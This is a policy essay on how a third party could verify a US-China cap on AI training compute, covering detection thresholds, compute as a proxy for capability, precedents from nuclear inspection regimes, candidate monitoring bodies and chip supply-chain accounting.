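The most drastic pause, in which both countries switched off their AI chips, would be the easiest to verify. A monitor could confirm that the chips drew no power and would not need to know anything about their software. But people and businesses use those chips for inference all day. Nearly all the technical difficulty of verifying a cap or a pause comes from wanting to stop some computations while allowing others on the same machines.

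### How large a breach, how surely and how soon

No monitor can be sure of finding every breach, so an agreement needs a detection goal. The IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity", before a state could make a weapon from it. The deadline is usually one month for plutonium that is ready to use and three months for plutonium still in spent fuel.

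For the example agreement, the obvious significant quantity is 10^27 undeclared operations. Unlike 8 kilograms of plutonium, this figure has no basis in physics, and the agreement would also have to specify which operations to count together. A company might put 6 × 10^26 operations into a model and another 6 × 10^26 a month later, or divide the work among several firms or countries. The simplest rule would count every operation that went into a finished model, including the training of any earlier model it was built from, so that a developer could not avoid the limit by giving each stage a different name.

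The monitor would also need to account for chip use very accurately. A country with five million chips like the H200, each achieving 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could perform about 6.3 × 10^28 operations in a year, enough for 63 runs at the threshold. One undeclared run would take up only 1.6 percent of the country's chip time for the year. If the monitor could explain 95 percent of all chip time, the remaining 5 percent would be enough for three illegal runs, or six if the country doubled its stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart propose a test in which operators show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

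The timing of checks matters as much as their accuracy. A training run at the threshold on 300,000 chips takes about 96 days. Suppose a monitor makes an independent check every 30 days, each with a 54 percent chance of catching the run. If the run starts just after a check, three more take place before it ends, and the chance that all three miss it is 0.46³, or about 10 percent. The monitor therefore has about a 90 percent chance of catching the run, which matches the IAEA's figure. But the last check comes on day 90, when the model is almost finished. If only the first two come early enough to be useful, the chance of timely detection falls to 79 percent. In the simple model of trust in the first section, that drop would raise the confidence a government needs in its rival from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent.

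A developer with a million chips could finish the same run in 29 days, before the first monthly check. The deadline would therefore have to depend on the largest number of chips a party could use together, and shorten as companies built more. Daley argues that the design must include monitoring during training, because finding a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model would be too late to warn anyone.

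Engineers can estimate what each level of assurance would require, but they cannot decide which level is enough. Daley gives the example of the nuclear test ban negotiations in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

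A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and treated the remaining risk as disqualifying, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to do without being caught. Critics could make the same argument against the example agreement, because they can always imagine a smaller or more scattered run. The two governments could limit this by writing the detection goal and the acceptable rate of false alarms into the agreement, which would acknowledge that the monitor won't catch everything.

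### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The governments presumably care about what a model can do, but the example agreement measures compute, mainly for practical reasons. Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy and hide than data and algorithms. Daley adds that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, all of which can produce evidence before the model is finished. A test of the model's abilities would come later and require access to the model.

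A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective over time because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train now would take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years.

Other evidence gives very different rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, which is a little less than doubling every year. But their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold, and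 left out anything companies kept secret.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI start-up Magic, suggests that the secret part could be large. Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the operations. If a gain of that size held at larger scales, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations could match a run of 10^27 operations using DeepSeek's methods, and nobody would have to declare the smaller run. Magic's own runs were far smaller, so this is an extrapolation from one company's figures.

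A model learns to predict text in pretraining, which has usually been the largest stage of training, but it also gains capability in later stages. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers and successful actions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute overall than the earlier GPT-4.5, though it expected GPT-6 to reverse this. The example agreement can cover reinforcement learning by counting it as part of the training run. It cannot cover inference this way because, as Daley notes, reasoning models can gain new capabilities from more computation while they work on an answer, without any new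 training run.

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that show both problems. The figures give the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

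A faster fall could come from more compute, better methods or both, but only better methods make the threshold less meaningful. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. If so, the recent rate probably will not last. The measurements are also open to doubt because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the test set is small.

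The earlier, flatter part of the curve is just as much of a problem for a compute threshold. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A monitor that watched only pretraining would have seen little change while the models became much more capable.

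OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the loss itself could serve as a shared measure and inform common safety standards (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). This measure would account for better pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to push reinforcement learning harder.

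A more basic disadvantage of loss is that an outside monitor could not detect it with a satellite or electricity meter. The host would have to run its secret model on an agreed text and report the score. A government trying to evade a limit would want a poor score, and could easily get one by submitting a weaker model. Compute measures capability less well but is harder to fake, so it is probably the better starting point for two governments that distrust each other. Loss could be a useful second measure once the monitor could confirm which model it was testing.

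### Keeping the threshold up to date

Supporters of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that the parties would revise the number as methods improve, but revising it would be much harder than changing a figure in a document.

The monitor would first have to establish how fast efficiency is improving. Published estimates range from less than twofold a year to a 50-fold advantage for one company, and the best information is in AI companies' private records. The companies would have to share some of it with the monitor, or the monitor would have to train its own test models and accept that its methods were out of date.

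A lower threshold would also require a system designed to monitor a few dozen giant data centres to cover hundreds or thousands of ordinary ones. If efficiency tripled every year and the threshold fell to match, the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations after four years. A run of that size lasting 100 days would need only about 3,600 chips, compared with 290,000 for a run of 10^27. Scher and Thiergart worry about a government splitting a large run among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. After four years of such revisions, any one of those sites could carry out a run at the threshold alone.

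Whether the threshold should fall depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the danger is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If each government mainly wants to know when the other is about to move ahead, they could leave the threshold alone or even raise it. Scher and Thiergart explain that developers with the most compute may continue to have the most capable models, provided that everyone has access to similar methods. Monitoring only the largest runs would then still cover the leaders. But a country that made a secret breakthrough could move ahead with a run too small to declare.

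Revising a training threshold would not make it cover capability gained at inference. The agreement would need a separate rule for that, perhaps a limit on how many chips may run a single model at once, with its own method of checking.

Daley considers compute a useful indicator in the near term but expects the object of monitoring to change with the technology. Scientists spent two decades developing the test ban's monitoring methods, whereas Daley thinks AI would need short, repeated rounds of joint testing. The agreement would also need a rule for what happens when the parties cannot agree on a revision. If every change required both signatures, a government that benefited from an outdated threshold could keep it by refusing to sign. Lowering the threshold automatically each year unless both governments voted to stop it would avoid that veto, but they would have to accept a schedule before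 they knew how fast the technology would move.

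## Who could act as the third party, and what would it need?

When two governments limit each other's weapons, they nearly always do the inspecting themselves. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Under bilateral treaties, each party's own officials inspected the other in 95 percent of cases, and institutions supplied the inspectors in only 4.9 percent. Those percentages suggest that 61 of the 99 mechanisms were bilateral, so an institution probably did the inspecting in just three of those 61.

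Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to the number of countries involved. Two countries can arrange visits to each other, but if the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention all inspected one another, 18,528 pairs of countries would have to do so. Governments probably have other reasons too. A government trusts its own officers more than an agency's, and it gets their full account instead of a summary. It also keeps some leverage, because it can shut out the other side's inspectors if the other side shuts out its own.

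The data record what governments chose but don't measure how well those choices worked. Many of the bilateral mechanisms probably come from a handful of US-Soviet treaties, so the 95 percent figure reflects the habits of two governments more than dozens of separate decisions. Those habits are still relevant because one of the two, the United States, would be a party to any AI deal with China. Even multilateral treaties, which need a common inspectorate much more, used institutional inspectors only 47.4 percent of the time.

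In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose following the bilateral tradition by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read the companies' messages, code and records of chip use. This would need no new technology and could check much subtler rules than those in the example agreement, such as limits on which skills a company may train into a model. Choussat and Khoja accept that each side would learn the other's trade secrets, but they think spies can steal most of them anyway.

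Giving a rival country's inspectors a standing right to read source code is a lot to ask of a company. New START's inspectors saw covered shapes on top of a missile. A third-party monitor could carry out much of the same inspection without putting a rival's officials in the building, and its findings would be harder to dismiss as partisan. If American inspectors accused China of an undeclared training run, Beijing could call it propaganda, and other governments would have little basis for deciding whom to believe. A neutral finding matters less to the United States and China themselves, since each has its own intelligence services and will form its own view whatever the monitor reports.

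### An American watch in the Sinai

Outsiders have occasionally monitored a deal between two states. Egypt and Israel had fought four wars by September 1975, when Israel agreed to pull back from the Giddi and Mitla passes, the traditional invasion routes across the Sinai desert. Israel wanted warning of any Egyptian advance but did not trust the United Nations to provide it, because UN observers had left the Sinai in 1967 at Egypt's request. So Israel suggested that Americans watch the passes, and Egypt agreed. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State who mediated the deal, said his government was "not particularly anxious to play this role", according to the CIA's history, *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*.

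The mission had a narrow job. It laid four fields of sensors across the approaches to the passes, including devices that could detect a vehicle's vibrations at about 500 metres and a person's at about 50. Staff at three watch stations then used telescopes and night-vision equipment to identify whatever set them off. About 6,000 vehicles a month went through, nearly all of them with permission. The Americans also checked the two surveillance stations that Egypt and Israel kept inside the UN buffer zone, one each. The deal limited each station to 250 staff, 18 vehicles and light arms. An American officer lived at each station's gate, sharing quarters with an Egyptian or Israeli officer, and logged everyone who came and went. The mission's director could inspect any part of either station without notice.

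When the Americans saw a violation, they told Egypt, Israel and the United Nations at the same time, usually within minutes. They had wanted to send these alerts only to the two stations in the desert, but both governments insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries. The Americans left enforcement to the UN force. By January 1980 the mission had reported 90 violations, all minor, and attributed 67 of them to Israel and two to Egypt. The difference was partly because Israel's forces were right beside the monitored area and Egypt's were about five miles from it. Still, the United States reported Israel's violations even though it was Israel's main backer.

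The mission was due to end under the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which is about as good an outcome as a monitor can have. But its success depended on who did the monitoring. When the director asked in 1977 whether the mission could hire people from other countries for support jobs, both governments refused, and credited the mission's success partly to its all-American staff. They wanted a powerful country that both hoped to stay on good terms with, more than a neutral one. No country is in that position with the United States and China. The mission's rule of sending the same alert to both capitals at once would be much easier to copy.

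### Seals and cameras at Yongbyon

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze five nuclear facilities in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The IAEA had not signed the deal, but the UN Security Council asked it to monitor the freeze. Its inspectors arrived about a month after the signing. They sealed equipment, set up cameras and visited with 20 minutes to an hour's notice. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, the IAEA was confident that work at all five facilities had stopped.

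It was much less sure about other parts of the deal. North Korea would not let inspectors put instruments on its tanks of liquid nuclear waste, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had made. Seals and cameras were not enough because the tanks connected to pipes that nobody could inspect. North Korea also decided case by case whether inspectors could enter some of the technical buildings. It told the inspectors that it had made only half the graphite blocks for one unfinished reactor and none for another, but they could not rule out a hidden stock.

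These disputes arose largely because the two sides disagreed about why the inspectors were there. The IAEA believed that North Korea's 1992 safeguards agreement was still in force and gave it wide powers. North Korea replied that it had accepted the monitoring only under the 1994 deal, which put off questions about the past until the new reactors were well under way. GAO points out that neither the deal nor the agreements that followed it defined how North Korea had to cooperate in preserving evidence.

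The freeze lasted until late 2002. That October, US officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which the freeze did not cover. The American-led consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea announced that the freeze was over. According to the IAEA, North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. Its official news agency said their mission had "naturally drawn to an end" (PBS, 2002), and they left on 31 December. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

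The IAEA's eight years of reliable evidence that a North Korean plutonium plant was idle had some value. But the agency concluded that it had "never had the complete picture" of the country's nuclear activities. Its access also depended on a bargain over oil and reactors to which it was not a party, so it lost that access when the bargain failed. It monitored only North Korea's side of the bargain. The consortium building the reactors had aimed to finish them by 2003 but poured the first concrete for one in August 2002, and inspectors had no role in judging that delay. Under the example agreement, both governments would have to admit the monitor on the same terms.

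### Two rivals with a shared inspectorate

The military governments of Argentina and Brazil sped up their nuclear programmes in the 1970s and early 1980s, and neither had given up the option of a bomb. After both countries returned to elected government, a group of technical experts began meeting every month to work out a common system for tracking nuclear material. In 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes it as the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency.

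Argentine engineers inspect Brazilian sites, and Brazilian engineers inspect Argentine ones. Most of the year they have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, but during an inspection they work for ABACC, a joint agency, and report to it. If headquarters can't resolve a discrepancy, it goes to a commission with two members from each country, which informs the government concerned. A government found to be breaking the agreement must put things right. As in party-on-party inspection, a plant manager has to let in an expert from the rival country, but ABACC sends the expert and judges the results.

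The IAEA, a true outsider, works alongside ABACC. A four-way agreement between Argentina, Brazil and the two agencies, which took effect in 1994, set out how the IAEA would check ABACC's findings. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) explains that the agencies share equipment and often inspect together but must each reach their own conclusions. That reassures other countries, which might otherwise worry that the two neighbours were covering for each other.

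Marzo and colleagues consider ABACC a success, though they all worked for it. It had carried out more than 3,200 inspections in three decades. In 2020, despite the pandemic, it carried out 114 inspections across Brazil and Argentina, which together had 75 nuclear sites.

ABACC worked under unusually good conditions, though. Two of its directors told Dunlap that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence between the countries, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. One of them, Sonia Fernández Moreno, doubted that the model would work elsewhere, because in South America engineers had come to trust each other before politicians did. American and Chinese officials have barely started to build that trust. Before the September talks, the Asia Society noted that US officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even when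 both attended the same international meetings.

### A finished system that nobody used

The closest precedent for an AI deal is the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the IAEA to monitor plutonium and uranium taken from nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on it from 1996 to 2002, and the two countries then dropped it. Much of the material was still in classified shapes. The IAEA's inspectors come from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries build a bomb, so the inspectors had to confirm what was in a container without learning anything about weapon design.

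The three considered trying to prove that each object was a real warhead or part of one, but chose a weaker test because that proof would have meant giving the agency reference measurements of actual weapons. According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, equipment would test whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. The inspectors would see only a pass or a fail. The group also assumed that the loss of 1 percent of the monitored stock could be strategically important. In the earlier example of five million chips, a single undeclared run would use a similar share, 1.6 percent, of a country's annual chip time.

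By November 2001 the United States and Russia had nearly agreed on a model verification agreement. But the new Bush and Putin administrations had little enthusiasm for it, and the parties closed the project the following year. Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout, later wrote that they decided to "call it a success, and walk away". He has an obvious stake in the initiative's reputation, but the three parties' working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job.

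According to a footnote in Shea's account, the two governments concluded a separate agreement in 2000 on disposing of surplus plutonium, which drew political attention away from the initiative. The IAEA first heard about the agreement when the negotiations were almost finished. This is more telling than the technical result, because the two powers were willing to study verification with an outsider for six years but negotiated their actual deal without one.

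### The candidates for AI

The table gives rough judgements on six candidates for monitoring the example agreement. None does well in every column.

| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Access | Acceptability to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New international agency | High | Needs building from nothing | Strong, if a treaty grants it | Doubtful for now |
| Joint US-China secretariat | Balanced between the two | Good, if both send experts | Good | Probably the best |
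| Neutral state | Open to pressure from both | Limited | Whatever the parties allow | Good as a host |
| National AI institutes | None from their own government | Strong but uneven | Domestic only | Good as local partners |
| Private evaluators | Depends on who pays | High | Mostly voluntary | Poor if they come from one side |
| Jointly vetted equipment | High, if both can examine it | Narrow | Continuous | Promising but untested |

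Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new agency and advise against handing AI to the IAEA. The agency would deal with companies as the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, does. It would collect power-grid data, chip export records and patterns of cloud use, much as the nuclear test ban's network collects seismic readings, and inspectors would follow up anything odd. The design is sensible for the kind of treaty they have in mind, one with many members, though they deliberately set aside whether Washington and Beijing would agree to it. It looks too big for a deal between two countries. Dozens of governments would want a say in how the agency treated American and Chinese data centres, and the two powers would have to agree on where to house it. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Asia Society, but Washington is unlikely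 to see that as neutral ground.

A joint secretariat would be quicker to set up and easier to change. Daley's design, the basis for the example agreement, includes one. So does the much stricter treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would be the first members of that treaty's governing council, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can revise the rules quickly. They also want the agreement to support each power's own efforts to verify compliance, so the technical body would add to national intelligence, not replace it.

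A joint body could deadlock. If it copied ABACC's commission, with two members from each country, the accused side could block any finding against itself. It would therefore be better to leave verdicts to the two governments. The secretariat could send both of them identical readings, as happened in the Sinai. A director from a third country could settle smaller matters, such as which site the inspectors visit next.

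Switzerland and Singapore are natural hosts for such a body. Geneva hosted the first US-China talks on AI in 2024, and Singapore hosted Trump's 2018 summit with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. People in both places have taken an interest in the problem. Greminger (2026), who heads a Geneva security institute, calls for a light global compact with shared definitions of extreme risk in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an essay published by a Singapore university. He does not suggest that Switzerland or Singapore should do the monitoring. Either would be better suited to hosting the body than to judging compliance, because a small state that trades heavily with both powers would find it uncomfortable to accuse one of them and would have to recruit most of the experts from abroad.

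The national AI institutes know more about testing models but cannot be third parties, because each belongs to one side. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but no power to regulate. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. As the Asia Society recounts, the White House forced out its new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutes that does no testing of its own, although several of its members do. Both could still serve as national authorities, like those Argentina and Brazil kept when they set up ABACC, dealing with the operators at home and answering the joint agency's questions.

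Private evaluators have some of the best testers. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* suggests that a neutral body set safety standards and that authorised auditors test both countries' models against them. That could work for a finished model, which an auditor can test without visiting the company's data centre. It would be harder to have auditors watch a training run inside a data centre, because each government would probably treat an evaluator from the other country much like an official of that country. Private firms could still supply staff under somebody else's authority. In the Sinai in 1978, 138 of the 160 staff worked for a contractor, E-Systems, while government employees kept the top jobs, the posts at the surveillance stations and the secure communications.

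Equipment that both sides have examined would reduce the need to trust any of these people. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's data, institutions already used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors did. But somebody still has to install a device, repair it and go to see why it has stopped transmitting. The host country can also switch the equipment off, as North Korea did with the cameras at Yongbyon.

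On this evidence, the most promising monitor is a joint secretariat in a neutral country, with some staff from third countries and equipment that both governments have vetted. It would resemble ABACC more than the OPCW. It would be a weaker third party than the term suggests, because it would be independent of each government but not of the two together. If other countries also wanted assurance, they would need a separate outside body to check its findings, as the IAEA does with ABACC's.

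### A right to enter and laws to back it

The monitor should be a party to the agreement so that it can invoke its own rights under it. ABACC and the IAEA can do this because they are both parties to their four-way agreement with Argentina and Brazil. At Yongbyon, the IAEA had to argue about which of two documents was the basis for its access. The example agreement would need to list the kinds of site that inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give, what they may install and which records they may read. It should also preserve their access during other disputes, because North Korea expelled inspectors after losing its oil shipments and Russia stopped New START inspections during a war. No clause can force a government to comply, but expelling inspectors would at least be a clear breach.

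Some of the chips will be in neither country. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in a third country, an agreement between Washington and Beijing gives the monitor no right to go there. The monitor would also need the host country's permission.

A treaty binds governments, but companies own most of the chips, so each country would have to pass its own laws to make operators cooperate. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the existing rules. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, but participation is voluntary and the order rejects compulsory licensing. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, and New York allows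 about 72 hours for such reports. China's frameworks also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents.

Lawmakers are already used to counting operations. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use roughly 10^26 operations as a marker for the most advanced systems, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reports a proposal for an international reference band from 10^26 to 10^27. The example agreement's threshold is at the top of that band. But most of these rules apply to a finished model or to something that has already gone wrong, and the agreement needs duties that begin earlier. Operators would have to register their chips, report a large run before it started, keep records that they could not alter undetected, and admit inspectors. Cloud providers would have to find out what their biggest customers were doing, because a developer may own no chips.

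Argentina and Brazil dealt with this by having both congresses ratify their agreement, which gave it the force of law and put strict duties on nuclear operators. US approval of an AI deal could take longer. Congress spent more than a month on the Sinai mission, which involved only 200 civilians, and the delay nearly upset the timetable for the troop withdrawals.

### Staff, laboratories and money

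Existing inspectorates are smaller than their reputations suggest. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and the test ban organisation's monitoring network has 337 facilities. The verification budget is roughly $150 million at the IAEA and $100 million at the test ban organisation, while ABACC runs on about $5 million a year, split equally between Brazil and Argentina.

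As a rough estimate, an AI monitor that sent three inspectors to each of 40 large data centres for five days every month would make 480 visits and use 7,200 inspector-days a year, about eight times ABACC's 889 in 2020. If each inspector can spend 150 days a year in the field, the monitor would need 48 of them. If the two governments want two inspectors on site at every hour, each data centre would need about ten people to cover the shifts, or 400 in total. The choice between monthly visits and constant presence depends mostly on how far both sides trust the equipment between visits. Lowering the threshold would bring in many more sites. With 400 data centres, even monthly visits would take 480 inspectors.

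Recruiting inspectors may be harder than paying for them. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. AI laboratories would also want to hire any inspector good enough to catch them cheating, whereas nuclear inspectors have few private employers to choose from. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years. A monitor for AI would do better to offer long careers and much higher salaries, and to require inspectors to wait before joining a company they had inspected.

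ABACC's solution of borrowing engineers from industry would be hard to apply to AI. A Brazilian engineer can inspect an Argentine reactor and return to work without doing much harm, but an engineer who had spent a week with a competitor's training records could take valuable ideas back to their employer. The inspectors would also need clearance from both governments. The Sinai mission considered hiring local Bedouin for unskilled jobs but decided against it, partly because Egypt and Israel would both have had to run background checks on each of them. There may not be many AI engineers whom both Washington and Beijing would clear. The Asia Society notes that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, so the United States does have some cleared specialists, but they are the people China would be least willing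 to admit.

The monitor would also need laboratories. ABACC has none and sends samples to existing ones, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse Brazilian uranium. For AI, the monitor would need a workshop for taking apart chips and monitoring devices, and a computing cluster for rerunning samples of declared work. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are like the H200 but with less memory, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a cluster of 1,000 would cost around $31 million before buildings and power. Using either country's facilities would save money, but the other country would have to believe that nobody had tampered with them, which is another reason to put the cluster in a neutral state.

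All this is cheap compared with what it would monitor. Employing 400 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $200 million a year. The 300,000 chips that could finish a run at the threshold in under 100 days would cost a little over $9 billion at the same H100 price. One government's refusal to pay its half during a quarrel is a greater danger than the size of the bill. The parties could reduce that risk by paying several years in advance.

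### Procedures that can change

The inspection rules that the OPCW adopted in 1997 still largely work, because chemical weapons have changed little since. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so an AI monitor would have to revise its procedures continuously. The Trilateral Initiative took six years to design a test for plutonium, which did not change in that time. An AI monitor could face three to twelve rounds of change in six years.

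ABACC's founders put the basic principles, such as when safeguards on material begin and end, in an annex that the two countries can change only by amending the treaty. They put the detailed procedures in a separate document that ABACC's commission can update, and a technical manual adapts them to each site. A similar division would help the example agreement. The treaty could fix the duty to declare, the right of entry and a list of things that inspectors may never collect. The secretariat's engineers could then change the sampling rates, record formats and approved instruments without new approval from either legislature.

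The commission would still need both sides' votes to approve a new manual, so a government could weaken the monitoring by letting the old one go out of date. It would be safer to let the engineers' latest version take effect provisionally while the two governments argued about it. Giving each manual an expiry date would not solve the problem, because a government that disliked inspections might be happy to have no manual. Both governments would have to trust the engineers to respect the treaty's list of forbidden data, and would probably agree to provisional updates only after the secretariat had worked for a few years without a leak.

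## Could a monitor count the chips and find hidden data centres?

A monitor cannot check what a chip is doing until it knows where the chip is. Under the example agreement, the two governments would first declare their AI chips and data centres. The monitor would then compare the declarations with production and sales records, inspect a random sample of chips, and search for undeclared chips. The first three steps are ordinary auditing and would probably work well for chips made after the agreement began. The search is much harder, especially for smaller runs, which need fewer chips and less power.

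A government that wanted to cheat could misuse chips the monitor knew about or use others it didn't know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that a rational cheat would choose whichever route was less likely to be detected.

### What each side would declare

A useful declaration would list every site that holds AI chips, with the owner, model and serial number of each chip. Owners would report whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. Baker and colleagues reason that a rival gains little from knowing where a company keeps its chips, whereas records of what the chips do would contain the company's models and algorithms.

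The agreement would need a minimum cluster size for reporting. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. That limit suits a treaty that prohibits training above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the example agreement's threshold. Sixteen H100s would take nearly 5,000 years to perform 10^27 operations, so the example agreement could set its minimum at perhaps 1,000 chips, which would exempt most universities and small companies. A cheat would then need about 290 unreported clusters just under that size, working together, to finish a run in 100 days.

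Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips as well as the buildings that house them. Developers can link several sites for one training run, so a list of very large buildings would miss some of the capacity that matters. Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that other kinds of computing used more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity, and some of those buildings run governments' classified networks. Inspecting every data centre would cause many disputes and yield very little information. Chips also come from a small number of factories, where a monitor could start counting them.

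### From the factory to the rack

A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and fewer than 20 plants make them, according to Scher and Thiergart. These plants print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. For the finest patterns they use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Other factories cut up the wafers, join each chip to stacks of fast memory and assemble the results into servers. At each handover, one company sends an invoice and another counts what arrives. A monitor could compare the two sets of records to find the step at which any chips went missing, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's accounts with its material.

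Inspectors would need to count the working chips after testing and watch the plant destroy the failures, because counting wafers would not be accurate enough. Suppose a plant processes 100,000 wafers in a year, each with room for 60 large chips. If 60 percent of the chips work, the plant makes 3.6 million, and if 65 percent work, it makes 3.9 million. Manufacturers treat the failure rate as a trade secret, and a plant that overstated it by five percentage points could hide 300,000 chips, enough for a training run at the threshold.

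Most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so counting them at the plant would require the cooperation of the authorities in Taipei, whom Beijing does not recognise as a government. The monitor could start with Nvidia's sales records instead, but a company can alter its records more easily than it can mislead an inspector at the plant.

China also makes its own chips, and outsiders can only estimate how many. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100. If the combined total were a quarter too low, there would be nearly 380,000 extra chips, which could complete a run at the threshold in about 100 days if they were all 910Cs. Outside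 estimates are therefore too rough for this purpose, and the monitor would need inspectors in Chinese chip plants.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Even a much smaller industry could cross the fixed threshold in the example agreement, although the gap matters for who wins a race.

A monitor could also estimate Huawei's output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, because each AI chip needs a known amount and the memory is scarcer in China than the processors themselves. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 2 million H100s shipped in 2024. Eleven percent of that would be 220,000 chips,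 which could finish a run at the threshold in a little over four months, so the monitor would have to account for memory as carefully as for processors.

### Chips that are already missing from the books

Millions of AI chips were in use before anybody proposed to register them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where these chips were.

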